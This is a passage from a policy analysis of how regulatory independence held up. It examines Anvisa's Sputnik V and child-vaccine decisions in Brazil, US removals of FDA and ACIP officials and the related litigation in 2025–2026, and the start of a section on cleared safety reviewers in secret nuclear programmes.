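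Control over appointments therefore matters as much as the rules for meetings. In early 2026, the FDA's *Roster of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* listed seven vacancies, which the agency's leaders could fill with people of their choice. Baylor and Goodman propose requiring public committee votes on major emergency decisions. This would stop the FDA from skipping the meeting, as it did with boosters in November 2021, but a commissioner could still choose who votes.

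## Brazil's regulator and the Sputnik V vaccine

Brazilian law protects the directors of the country's health regulator, the Agência Nacional de Vigilância Sanitária (Anvisa), which approves medicines and vaccines. They serve fixed terms, and the government can dismiss them early only for stated causes. FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn had no such protection in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, Anvisa's directors came under pressure from state governors who wanted the Russian vaccine Sputnik V, and then from President Jair Bolsonaro, who objected to vaccinating children.

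### How the law protects Anvisa's directors

Five directors run Anvisa and decide by majority vote. The president nominates them and the Senate questions and confirms them. Since 2019, nominees have also needed relevant experience and academic training that fits the post, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova Lei Geral das Agências Reguladoras*. Directors serve five-year terms and cannot be reappointed, so they have less reason to please the president who chose them. They lose office early only if they resign, a court or disciplinary process finds against them, or they break specific legal prohibitions.

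*Inovações em Direito Administrativo*, an ESMPU training text for federal prosecutors, explains that Anvisa settles disputes over its decisions internally, with no appeal to the political authority above it. No Brazilian minister can therefore overrule its board the way US health secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA on Plan B.

The protection covers only confirmed directors, and vacancies are common. In October 2020 only one of Anvisa's five directors held a permanent term, according to Congresso em Foco. Antonio Barra Torres, a navy doctor and an ally of Bolsonaro, had been running the agency as a substitute since 2019. The Senate confirmed him and three others in October 2020. Congresso em Foco's *Senado veta indicações políticas e de parentes em agências reguladoras* notes that a late nomination also shortens the new director's term. A president who leaves posts empty therefore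 reduces the protection of whoever fills them.

### The governors' requests for Sputnik V

In March 2021 Brazil's Congress passed a law allowing states and cities to import Covid-19 vaccines that Anvisa had not approved, if one of several listed foreign regulators, including Russia's health ministry, had approved them. Applicants had to supply the foreign regulator's technical report, which had to be able to prove that the vaccine met international standards of quality, efficacy and safety. Anvisa had seven working days to decide, or 30 days if the report was missing.

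Ten states asked for a total of about 29.6 million doses of Sputnik V, developed by the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow. The governors had a strong case for urgency, because Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Brazilians a day and vaccines were scarce. But none of the ten applications contained the Russian report, according to *Voto nº 120/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA* (Campos, 2021), the written opinion of Alex Machado Campos, the director who handled the requests.

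An order by Brazil's Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2021) gave Anvisa 30 days from 29 March to decide on the request from the north-eastern state of Maranhão to import the vaccine. If the agency missed the deadline, Maranhão could import the vaccine on its own responsibility, so Anvisa could not block the import by delaying, as agencies under pressure often can. The judge also ruled that Anvisa could not refuse to assess the request simply by citing missing documents or possible risks.

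Anvisa tried to gather the evidence itself. It asked regulators in Russia, Argentina and Mexico for information but got no conclusive answers. It also sent inspectors to two Russian factories. The Russian side said there was no time to arrange permits and did not let the inspectors into the Gamaleya Institute, which carried out all the quality tests on the finished vaccine.

### The April refusal

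The board met by video on the evening of 26 April. The meeting lasted five hours, and Anvisa broadcast it on YouTube, as TASS reported. The heads of the units for medicines, factory inspection and safety monitoring presented their findings before the directors voted.

Their most serious objection concerned the adenoviruses, which normally cause colds, that carry the vaccine into the body. Sputnik V's developer had designed them not to multiply, but its own documents allowed up to 1,000 multiplying viruses in a dose of 100 billion viral particles. An FDA guide on gene therapy allows one per 30 billion particles, or about three per dose, so the Russian limit was some 300 times looser. Nobody had studied where such viruses went in the body or how long they stayed.

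Staff also found that the developer had not shown that vaccine made in 1,000-litre tanks matched the first trial batches, which were made in 5-litre tanks. The papers on the main trial did not describe how doctors had confirmed Covid-19 cases or checked side effects. The reported efficacy was 91.6 per cent, but Anvisa could not verify the figure without the underlying data.

All five directors voted to refuse the import. According to the minutes, Anvisa's *Ata da Reunião Extraordinária Pública nº 7* (2021), Barra Torres pointed out that three technical units had advised against it and that the directors would need very solid arguments to override them. Campos wrote that relaxing the safety requirements would be "unthinkable, unethical and irresponsible".

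The developer replied that Anvisa had made "incorrect and misleading statements" without testing the vaccine, according to The Moscow Times (2021), and its Twitter account announced a defamation case. Anvisa had indeed relied on documents, but Agência Brasil's *Brazil drug regulator rejects import and use of Sputnik V* (2021) quotes the head of the regulator's medicines unit as describing multiplying viruses in the batches analysed. Russia's health ministry later said that two laboratories had found no such viruses in any batch. The ministry's report also showed that the permitted limit had since fallen from 1,000 to 50 per dose, which makes it hard to dismiss Anvisa's objection to the original limit.

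The developer also hinted at foreign interference, writing that it hoped "science, and not pressures from another country" would decide, according to The Brazilian Report. The suspicion had some basis, since the US health department's annual report for 2020 listed persuading Brazil to reject the Russian vaccine among the department's diplomatic work. But the file did have gaps, and American lobbying does not explain why Gamaleya kept the inspectors out.

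Refusing Sputnik V risked avoidable deaths, since Covid-19 was killing about nine in every million Brazilians each day in mid-May. If the vaccine worked as well as its trial suggested, each day that a million people at average risk went without it would have meant about eight avoidable deaths. The actual toll was probably much smaller, because the states had told Anvisa that production of their doses would start only after the agency gave permission.

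### The June permission

In late May several of the states finally sent the Russian report. The north-eastern governors also offered to sign a formal commitment, study how well the vaccine worked, monitor side effects and have every batch tested. On 4 June, after meeting for about seven hours, the board voted 4–1 to allow imports for six states, a decision Pharmaceutical Technology called a U-turn.

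The permission was narrow. In *Voto nº 163/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA* (Campos, 2021), Campos set 22 conditions, including these:

- Only healthy adults under 60 could receive the vaccine, and pregnant or breastfeeding women could not.
- Every batch needed a certificate showing that it contained no multiplying adenovirus, and a Brazilian government laboratory had to release it.
- States had to run a study of the vaccine's effectiveness and report serious side effects within 24 hours.

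Each state could import enough vaccine for 1 per cent of its population. Across the six states, that came to 928,000 doses for about 464,000 people, or 3.5 per cent of what they had requested. Recipients had to be told that Anvisa had not approved the vaccine. Eleven days later the board allowed seven more states to import on the same terms, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Acre está fora de nova autorização da Anvisa para uso emergencial* (2021).

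### Did the board keep its standard?

The June decision did not change the standard for emergency use. Rádio Cultura Foz's *Com restrições, Anvisa autoriza importação de Covaxin e Sputnik V* (2021) stressed that Anvisa had not granted Sputnik V an emergency authorization. Congress had openly created a looser route for imports, and the states had now supplied the document whose absence had counted against them in April. The conditions on the imports also directly addressed the worst safety problem.

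The law required a report capable of proving that the vaccine met international standards, and Anvisa's medicines unit concluded that the report on Sputnik V could not. The only director to vote no, Cristiane Jourdan Gomes, quoted the unit at length in *Voto nº 121/2021/SEI/DIRE3/ANVISA* (Gomes, 2021). The unit found the report superficial and the governors' safeguards insufficient, and thought the board should consider an import only after resolving the critical uncertainties.

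McGeever and Paraguassu reported in *Brazil’s Anvisa approves Russian Sputnik V vaccine, with conditions* that the board had followed its staff's recommendation. This is only partly right, because the medicines unit proposed conditions to apply if the directors approved the import but did not advise them to approve it.

Campos wrote that directors needed a broader view than their specialists and had to weigh the death toll and the shortage of vaccines. He relied on Russia's registration as proof of quality, safety and efficacy, and acknowledged that Anvisa had not applied its ordinary criteria. Gomes objected that giving the vaccine to fewer people did not make it less uncertain. This is true of the risk to each person, but a small, closely monitored rollout limits the total harm if something goes wrong.

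On balance, the board relaxed its evidence requirements but kept control of the risk. Its decision the same day on Covaxin, an Indian vaccine, supports this reading. The federal health ministry wanted 20 million doses. The board had unanimously refused in March, but in June it allowed 4 million, although the Indian regulator's report was still missing. Staff had warned that extra controls could not make up for the missing data. Volunteers in Covaxin's main trial had been followed for an average of about 45 days, short of the two months that Anvisa, like the FDA, expected for emergency use.

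In practice, the conditions on Sputnik V were close to a refusal. The north-eastern states suspended their purchase in August 2021 without having used any doses.

### Bolsonaro and the vaccination of children

On 16 December 2021 Anvisa authorized Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. Bolsonaro, who opposed vaccinating children, said in a live broadcast that evening that he had asked for the names of the officials responsible so that he could make them public. Directors had already received death threats over the issue in the autumn. More threats followed the broadcast, and Anvisa asked for police protection for its directors and staff.

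In early January 2022, Bolsonaro asked in an interview what interest lay behind Anvisa's authorization. Barra Torres answered on 8 January with a public letter telling the president to order a police investigation at once if he had any evidence of corruption, and otherwise to retract. Bolsonaro said that he had accused nobody of corruption and called the letter aggressive. Barra Torres stayed in office and the authorization remained in force.

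The president's side could still delay vaccination because the health ministry controlled the purchase and distribution of vaccines. The ministry held a public consultation and a hearing on whether to vaccinate children. The Supreme Court had given the government until 5 January to explain its plans, and the ministry announced the programme that day. The first child was vaccinated on 14 January, 29 days after Anvisa's decision.

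The demand for names also made the agency's openness a risk to its staff. Anvisa's specialists had presented their findings on Sputnik V on camera, under their own names, which made them harder for directors to ignore but also easy to find. Fixed terms protect directors from dismissal, but they don't protect anyone's family from threats.

### How much the fixed terms explain

The Sputnik V refusal is weak evidence that fixed terms protect regulators. The pressure came mainly from governors, who had no power to dismiss the directors. Many of the governors opposed Bolsonaro, so refusing them carried little risk of angering him. But his government had also agreed to buy doses, according to Embassy News' *Itamaraty e Ministério da Saúde divulgam nota em apoio a diálogo*.

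Rômison Mota, one of the five directors who voted in April, was a substitute without the protection of a full term. He voted the same way as his protected colleagues. One vote proves little, but it suggests that the staff findings would have been enough for a refusal even without that protection.

The March refusal of Covaxin is a better test, since the request came from the president's health ministry. The dispute over vaccinating children is better still, because Bolsonaro personally attacked the decision and had a record of getting rid of health officials who disagreed with him. In April 2020 he fired his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, after clashes over social distancing. The next minister, Nelson Teich, resigned within a month amid a dispute over chloroquine. Neither minister had a fixed term. Barra Torres, whom Bolsonaro had nominated, defied him more publicly than either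 and served until December 2024, two years after Bolsonaro left office.

The comparison is imperfect, because presidents expect loyalty from ministers and the politics of vaccines had changed by 2022. Most Brazilians wanted to be vaccinated, and an election was nine months away. Still, the law is the most obvious reason why Bolsonaro attacked Barra Torres in public instead of replacing him.

The other explanations better account for what the board decided. Staff reports gave the directors their reasons in April, but in June four directors went further than the medicines unit advised. Both meetings were public, so publicity alone cannot explain why the board refused in April and gave permission in June. The courts pushed Anvisa to decide quickly on Sputnik V and later pushed the government to act on Anvisa's decision about children. Fixed terms, which also did not change between April and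 June, made it safer for directors both to say no to the president and to overrule their own specialists.

Because of that second freedom, some politicians want a way to remove directors who fail at the job. Senator Beto Faro's report on a 2020 bill describes a proposal to let the Senate dismiss a director for an unjustified and manifest failure of duty, at the request of the president or a third of senators. The Senate would have to give reasons. If a board refused a popular vaccine in an emergency, its directors' jobs would then depend on how senators interpreted "failure".

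## The removal of US vaccine officials and advisers in 2025 and 2026

American health officials lack the fixed terms that protect Anvisa's directors in Brazil. During 2020 the White House quarrelled with the FDA's experts but left most of them in their posts. In 2025 President Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist, his health secretary. Kennedy and his deputies then began replacing officials and advisers. Political leaders had wanted a vaccine approved sooner in 2020, but from 2025 they mostly wanted to restrict vaccines.

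### Marks's exit and the staff cuts

Peter Marks, who had threatened in 2020 to resign if a vaccine was approved prematurely, was still running the FDA's vaccine centre when Kennedy took office. He submitted his resignation on 28 March 2025. According to press reports, a health department official had told him to resign or be dismissed. Marks wrote in his letter that Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". The department replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he would not support its plans.

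A threat to resign protects a standard only against a leader who would lose something if the official left. Marks's threat mattered in 2020 because the White House needed the public to trust the vaccine. Kennedy didn't need that trust, and many of his supporters were glad to see Marks go. In the simple model of a leader's choice, Kennedy lost almost nothing by removing Marks.

The day before Marks resigned, the department announced that it would cut about 10,000 jobs, including about 3,500 at the FDA. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers. But they included staff who answered public records requests at the health agencies, which made it harder for reporters to learn what was happening. Senior scientists also left later. Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist who had worked at the FDA for about 25 years, became head of its drug centre in November 2025 and decided to retire about three weeks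 later.

### How the FDA handled Novavax's vaccine

Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine had been in use under an emergency authorization since July 2022. In June 2024, the company applied for full approval for everyone aged 12 and over. The FDA's target date for a decision was 1 April 2025, four days after Marks handed in his resignation.

Under FDA policy, the decision belonged to the career scientists in the vaccine centre. Commissioners and political appointees step in only when those scientists disagree among themselves, according to four former officials quoted in BioSpace's *Novavax Approval Process a Potential ‘Harbinger’ of Threat to FDA Integrity*. The decision on Novavax went differently:

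1. Before the April deadline, career staff recommended full approval, according to CSPI's *Former HHS, FDA officials say FDA deviated from standard practices*.
2. The commissioner's office paused the decision. Sara Brenner, the FDA's second-ranking official, had told vaccine staff to wait, according to an Associated Press report summarised in Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026).
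3. A few days later Kennedy said that the department was shifting its priorities to "multiple-antigen vaccines". An antigen is a part of a germ that a vaccine trains the immune system to recognize, and Novavax's vaccine contains only one.
4. On 16 May the FDA approved the vaccine for people aged 65 and over. Anyone aged 12 to 64 needed a health condition that put them at higher risk.
5. Days later, FDA leaders wrote in a medical journal that they would require new placebo-controlled trials of Covid-19 boosters for healthy adults under 65.

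The four former officials set out their objections in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 9 June. They said the FDA had always considered applications as they arrived, whatever the health department's priorities were. It normally announced major policy changes in guidance, after a public process, but this time it used press statements and a journal article. They also found it unusual that a political appointee was working inside the vaccine centre.

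Three of these critics had served in the health department under President Biden, and the fourth, Peter Lurie, runs CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, so they were not neutral. But they objected to the process and took no position on whether the restrictions were right. There was a scientific case for the restrictions, since several other rich countries already limited Covid-19 boosters to older and more vulnerable people.

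Brenner probably broke no law, because commissioners keep every power they delegate. But the decision departed from the FDA's standard, because the agency's leaders introduced new requirements only after staff had found that the application met the existing ones.

The custom that Brenner broke does not always protect good decisions. In 2016 the head of the drug centre, who held the delegated power to decide, overruled three reviewers to approve eteplirsen. Commissioner Robert Califf declined to intervene because, he wrote, he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. His deference protected her decision rather than the reviewers' judgment.

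Career staff had more success in another dispute a few weeks later. BioSpace relayed a report that Commissioner Marty Makary was behind a request to reject a drug for hereditary angioedema, a rare swelling disease. FDA scientists warned in internal messages that a rejection would be "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase American courts use when they strike down an agency's decision. The FDA approved the drug in early July. If the report is accurate, staff resisted the request by warning that the agency would probably lose a lawsuit. That argument was much weaker for emergency authorizations because Congress had largely barred courts from reviewing them.

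### The dismissal of all 17 ACIP members

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a vaccine. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive it. ACIP's advice matters more than that of most committees because Congress has made other laws depend on it. Once the CDC adopts an ACIP recommendation, private insurers must cover the vaccine, and ACIP also decides which vaccines the government buys for poor children.

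On 27 May 2025 Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, without consulting ACIP. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 ACIP members and began appointing replacements two days later, as Judge Brian Murphy recounts in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that prepare the committee's votes, calling the societies "special interest groups".

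Medical groups later challenged three of the votes the new committee took in 2025. In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it said that Covid-19 vaccination should no longer be routine and that each patient and doctor should decide. In December it voted 8–3 to give parents a similar choice about hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers had tested negative for the virus.

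ACIP's recommendations take effect only if the CDC's director adopts them. Susan Monarez, whom the Senate confirmed as director in July 2025, lost the job less than a month after taking office. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she agree in advance to approve whatever the new committee recommended. Kennedy denied it. His deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director.

The CDC had routinely recommended 17 vaccines for all children. On 5 January 2026 O'Neill cut that number to 11. The president had ordered a comparison with other countries' schedules, and O'Neill cited discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. He did not consult ACIP. Kennedy had by then chosen all its members, but the committee would still have had to discuss the evidence and vote in public.

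### The March 2026 court order

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 and later widened the case to cover the new committee and the January schedule. On 16 March 2026, Murphy ruled that they would probably win on both.

The ruling on the committee rests on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions it performs. A government regulation adds that a technical committee should include people with relevant qualifications, and ACIP's charter asks for expertise in vaccines or immunization. The judge found that at most six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines, and that Kennedy had skipped the screening the department had used for decades.

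He held that the CDC could not lawfully bypass ACIP on the January schedule. He added that the government's only stated reason for doing so was the president's instruction, and that an agency must still justify a decision it makes on a president's orders. He did not set aside Kennedy's May 2025 order, because either it was not a final decision or later changes had replaced it.

The judge suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. He denied the medical groups' request to ban ACIP from meeting. He also denied the government's request to suspend only enough members to restore balance, because he would then have been choosing the committee himself. The order is temporary, and he called the question of irreparable harm a close one.

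The order did not reinstate the 17 original members. US law restricts whom a health secretary may appoint to such a committee much more than whom the secretary may dismiss.

### A committee that cannot meet

The suspensions left ACIP with two members. By October it had cancelled two meetings, and Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, expected it to cancel a third. Most of the older recommendations stayed in force, but nobody could add new ones, such as an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, gave that example, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

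The government's lawyers told the appeal court that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the judge might block any new appointments as well. That risk only partly explains why he has not rebuilt it, because the order expressly left the department free to choose a lawful committee. The department was still inviting nominations in November, with a closing date of 31 December 2026.

ACIP's new charter, issued in June 2026, narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more weight on other ways of preventing disease. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* feared that it would lead to more limits on vaccines. The judge had relied partly on the old charter to decide what expertise members needed, so the new one could also make future appointments easier to defend.

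Kennedy was also restaffing a second panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had not met since 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

Medical societies have published their own vaccine schedules as alternatives to the CDC's. When the paediatricians' society published its schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned doctors that advice departing from the CDC's list was "not shielded from liability" under the federal vaccine injury law. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work a "Band-Aid" and said that they lacked the resources to replace ACIP. Federal law also does not oblige insurers to cover vaccines that only the societies recommend.

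### The appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. It accepted for the time being that the January schedule and the committee's votes would stay suspended. So even if it wins the appeal, the older childhood schedule will remain in effect until the case ends or a lawful committee recommends changes.

In Woodward and Zorn (2026), *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the Justice Department mainly argues that a court cannot review the advisers' appointments at all. Courts normally review an agency's final decisions, and the department contends that appointing an adviser decides nothing. An adviser's recommendation has no legal effect until the CDC's director adopts it, so the department argues that anyone harmed by a recommendation should challenge the director's decision.

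In 2025 the Supreme Court said that a similar panel on preventive health care stopped being an advisory committee once Congress gave its recommendations binding force. In *Scheduling Order* (Murphy, 2026), the judge asked both sides whether the same was true of ACIP. If it was, the fair balance rule would no longer apply. The medical groups replied that ACIP remained mainly advisory because its recommendations took effect only when the director adopted them. On that reading the rule could still apply, but the groups' answer also supports the government's claim that the appointments harmed nobody.

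A 2020 decision by the same appeal court favours the medical groups. It allowed scientists to challenge a government directive that excluded a class of researchers from advisory committees. The government argues that the earlier case involved one written policy, whereas Kennedy made separate appointments over seven months. If the court accepts that distinction, a secretary could avoid review of a policy by not putting it in writing.

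At the hearing in Boston on 6 October, some of the three judges seemed doubtful about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed a judge to block the appointees, and that it was hard to tell "what harm this relief was designed to address", as Raymond reported. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Moderna's flu vaccine

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine based on mRNA, the technology behind the company's Covid-19 vaccine. The agency usually refuses applications because they are incomplete. This time it objected to the trial's design, in which Moderna compared its product with a standard-dose flu vaccine. Under American guidance, stronger vaccines are preferred for people aged 65 and over.

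Moderna made the refusal public on 10 February and said the FDA had told it in 2024 that the comparison would be acceptable. Eight days later the company announced that the agency would review the vaccine after all. Under the compromise, Moderna asked for full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for older people, whom it would study in a further trial.

Publicity probably helped, because the FDA would have found it awkward to explain why it had changed its mind about the trial. But its objection had some merit, and the compromise addressed it. The agency then consulted its vaccine committee, VRBPAC, which met on 18 June and unanimously backed the vaccine.

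By late September the FDA had approved a new flu vaccine, presumably Moderna's, that had tested well in older adults (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*). But no recommendation could follow while ACIP was not functioning, and the laws that make insurers pay for a new vaccine depend on one. Many patients could therefore lack coverage for the vaccine even though the FDA's procedure had worked.

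### From Makary to Brenner at the FDA

Makary, whom the Senate had confirmed as FDA commissioner in March 2025, resigned on 12 May 2026. He later said that tobacco companies had used their connections in the administration to press him to approve fruit-flavoured vapes and that "I wouldn't do it". A White House official instead blamed "process at the FDA" and said that Kennedy had pushed for the resignation. Anti-abortion groups were also unhappy with how Makary had handled the abortion pill mifepristone. Inquisitr reports all three explanations, and it is unclear from the public evidence which mattered most. If Makary's account is true, he resisted pressure over a particular product as a political appointee with no legal protection.

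Kyle Diamantas, the agency's top food official, took over temporarily. He had repaired relations with drug companies, according to *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim, 2026). In November the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, just before a key Senate vote (Lupkin, 2026, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*). On 30 November Kennedy named Brenner, who had paused the Novavax decision, as the next acting commissioner.

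Brenner may be able to serve for some time without the Senate's approval. Federal law usually lets an acting head serve for 210 days after a post falls vacant, but the count restarts when the president withdraws a nomination. Counting from mid-November 2026, the limit would be about mid-June 2027, and another nomination would extend it. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

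Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the health committee, argued that a series of short-term leaders would be more open to the secretary's influence than a permanent commissioner. Senators can reject a nominee they consider too weak or too partisan, but they get no vote on an acting head. Confirmation is a check on who gets the job, however, and it did not keep Makary in office.

### What US law now says about dismissing officials

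For ninety years, the president's power to dismiss political appointees at will did not extend to members of independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court had upheld that rule in 1935.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overturned the 1935 decision by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be subject to dismissal by the president. The ruling directly covers only FTC commissioners, but the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause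 Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing its "distinct historical tradition".

Marks and the ACIP members would have lost their posts even if *Slaughter* had been decided the other way. Marks worked at the FDA, which has never been an independent commission. Committee members fall under an old principle that whoever appoints an official may also dismiss them, unless a statute provides otherwise. The decision matters more for future attempts to protect the FDA.

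The Court did not decide how far its reasoning extends to lower-ranking officers, or whether the civil service laws that protect career staff from arbitrary dismissal remain valid. Those laws rest largely on nineteenth-century rulings that *Slaughter* may have weakened.

In February 2026, the government's personnel office issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that influence policy. People in these posts lose most of their rights to appeal against dismissal. The office expected the category to cover about 50,000 jobs, and the president decides which ones. A scientist who signs vaccine approvals could plausibly count as influencing policy.

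### The administration's case

Kennedy explained the ACIP dismissals in a newspaper article the day he announced them. He wrote that the committee suffered from "persistent conflicts of interest" and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. Industry ties are common among vaccine advisers, and in his view the public would not trust the committee's advice until its members had none.

The health department added that most members had years left in their terms. Without removing them, the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028, the last year of Trump's term. An outgoing government can fill a committee with sympathetic members as easily as an incoming one can, and long terms let it influence policy after voters have replaced it.

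The underlying argument is about democracy. Vaccine recommendations affect what insurers must pay for, and some involve value judgements as well as science, such as how much a small risk to a healthy child should count. Nobody elects the experts who make them, so if the president cannot dismiss those experts, voters have no way to change decisions they dislike. Supporters of *Slaughter* make the same point about executive power in general. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, for example, stresses that the ruling gives the power of removal to "any president", whichever party wins.

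The government's lawyers applied this reasoning to the ACIP case. They warned that judges could use the March order as a template for vetting advisers across the government, and said that courts should not "displace the Executive's personnel choices". They also denied that the case was a fight between supporters and opponents of vaccines. They told the judge that the department wanted more people to take widely accepted vaccines, such as the measles vaccine, and hoped that a shorter schedule would win back parents' trust.

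### The critics' reply

Critics answer that the department could have used its existing rules for screening advisers to deal with conflicts of interest one member at a time. Instead, it dismissed all 17 members without finding that each had a conflict, then appointed replacements without the usual checks. The medical groups also argue that most of the new members shared Kennedy's views on vaccines, which is another kind of bias.

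There is not much evidence that either approach builds public trust. The judge noted that the government had hardly contested the medical groups' evidence that the changes put public health at risk. He found that evidence more convincing than an outside group's claims about the vaccines' dangers.

The critics can answer the argument from democracy by pointing out that voters also elect Congress, which required advisory committees to be fairly balanced and tied insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations. A secretary who ignores those laws overrides Congress in the name of the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, and the three dissenting justices suggested that Congress might never have given the agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them directly.

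The democratic argument is much stronger for general policy than for decisions about a single product. A government elected on a promise to recommend fewer childhood vaccines has a fair claim to try, provided it follows the law and explains its reasons. It has a weaker claim to delay one company's application after reviewers have found that the product meets the published requirements. Voters can judge a policy at the next election, but they will rarely know enough about an individual application to notice interference.

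The argument also depends on someone being responsible for decisions. Kennedy answers to the president, who answers to the voters, but the succession of acting officials at the FDA and the CDC makes it harder to tell who made each decision.

### Proposals for an independent FDA

In 2019 seven former FDA commissioners, who had served presidents of both parties, called for taking the agency out of the health department. This would have ended its oversight by health secretaries such as Kathleen Sebelius, who overruled the FDA on Plan B, and Alex Azar, whose office questioned the vaccine criteria in 2020. The president would still have had authority over the agency.

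After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot give the head of an independent FDA the kind of protection that Anvisa's directors have. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a law against private parties, and the FDA does that whenever it bars a company from selling a drug. The Federal Reserve's exemption rests on its own history, which the FDA doesn't share. Baylor and Goodman, both former FDA officials, suggested considering a fixed term for the commissioner. A fixed term could still encourage presidents to leave the commissioner in place, but it would probably not bind them.

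Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to do this:

- A board could run the agency and need a minimum number of members present (a quorum) before it could act.
- Important decisions could require more than a bare majority, so that at least one member from the other party had to agree.
- More officials could need Senate confirmation.
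- The law could require further procedures before the agency acted.

A quorum rule would have helped in 2020 but not in 2025. If a president dismissed members who opposed a premature approval, the board might be too small to approve anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. But a leader who wants to keep a vaccine off the market would benefit from a board that cannot act. ACIP, for example, has been unable to make new recommendations since March because it lacks a quorum.

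Congress could require the FDA to publish its reviewers' recommendations, and require any official who overrules one to sign a written explanation that a company could challenge in court. A president could still dismiss the reviewers, but their replacements would have to defend the decision on the evidence. Following such rules takes time, which can lead to more deaths in an epidemic, and the rules would give companies more opportunities to sue over justified rejections.

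### Which buffers held

| Buffer | What it rested on | What happened | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career staff decide on individual products | Custom, under powers the commissioner can take back | Brenner paused the Novavax approval | No |
| The FDA changes policy through public guidance | Custom | Its leaders announced new trial requirements in a journal | No |
| ACIP members serve out their terms | Custom | Kennedy dismissed all 17 | No |
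| VRBPAC reviews important new vaccines | Custom | It met and backed Moderna's flu vaccine | Yes |
| ACIP members have relevant expertise | Regulation and charter | The judge relied on both, and the department later rewrote the charter | Partly |
| Career staff keep their jobs when governments change | Statute, narrowed by regulation | A new rule exposes many posts to dismissal | Weakened |
| Advisory committees are fairly balanced | Statute | A court suspended 13 appointments | For now, but ACIP stopped working |
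| The CDC consults ACIP before changing its schedule | Long practice, supported by several statutes | A court suspended the January schedule | For now |
| The Senate confirms the FDA commissioner | Statute | An acting commissioner leads the agency | Partly |

Custom failed in three of the four cases. The exception is weak evidence that custom works, because nobody is known to have tried to stop VRBPAC from meeting. Custom protects an agency only while the agency's leaders value its reputation, and Kennedy's supporters already distrusted the FDA's scientists.

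Statutes gave more protection because outsiders could enforce them. The medical groups did not need the cooperation of anyone inside the government, and Kennedy could not dismiss the judge. But the groups needed money, lawyers, a legal right to sue and information about what the government had done. This information was available because Kennedy had announced the dismissals publicly, the committee voted in open meetings, and the new members' qualifications were easy to look up.

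The courts were also slow. The judge suspended the appointments 280 days after the dismissals, and by then the CDC had acted on the new committee's votes about flu, Covid-19 and hepatitis B vaccines. An appeals court may still restore Kennedy's appointees, but the 17 members he dismissed have no comparable prospect of returning.

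## Safety advisers inside secret nuclear programmes

The medical groups that took Kennedy to court built their case from open meetings and public announcements. When a programme is secret, however, outsiders cannot compare the evidence with the standard, and an advisory committee cannot meet in public to do it for them. The US government has relied instead on cleared reviewers, who are outside or semi-independent experts with the security clearance to see classified evidence.

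Reviewers with security clearances protect a standard only if they can object without losing their posts and someone with power hears their objections. Three American arrangements handle this differently. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons and licensed civilian reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the plants that build and dismantle the weapons. In the annual assessment, the heads of the three weapons laboratories report whether the weapons are still safe and reliable.

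| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who hears of a disagreement | Who can remove the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor committee before 1957 | Committee members and the Commission | The Commission, which could keep it private | The Commission |
| Reactor committee after 1957 | The same people | The public, except for classified parts | The Commission, which appointed members for four-year terms |
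| DNFSB | Members and staff with clearances from the Energy Department | The energy secretary, Congress and the public, except for classified parts | The president, probably at will |
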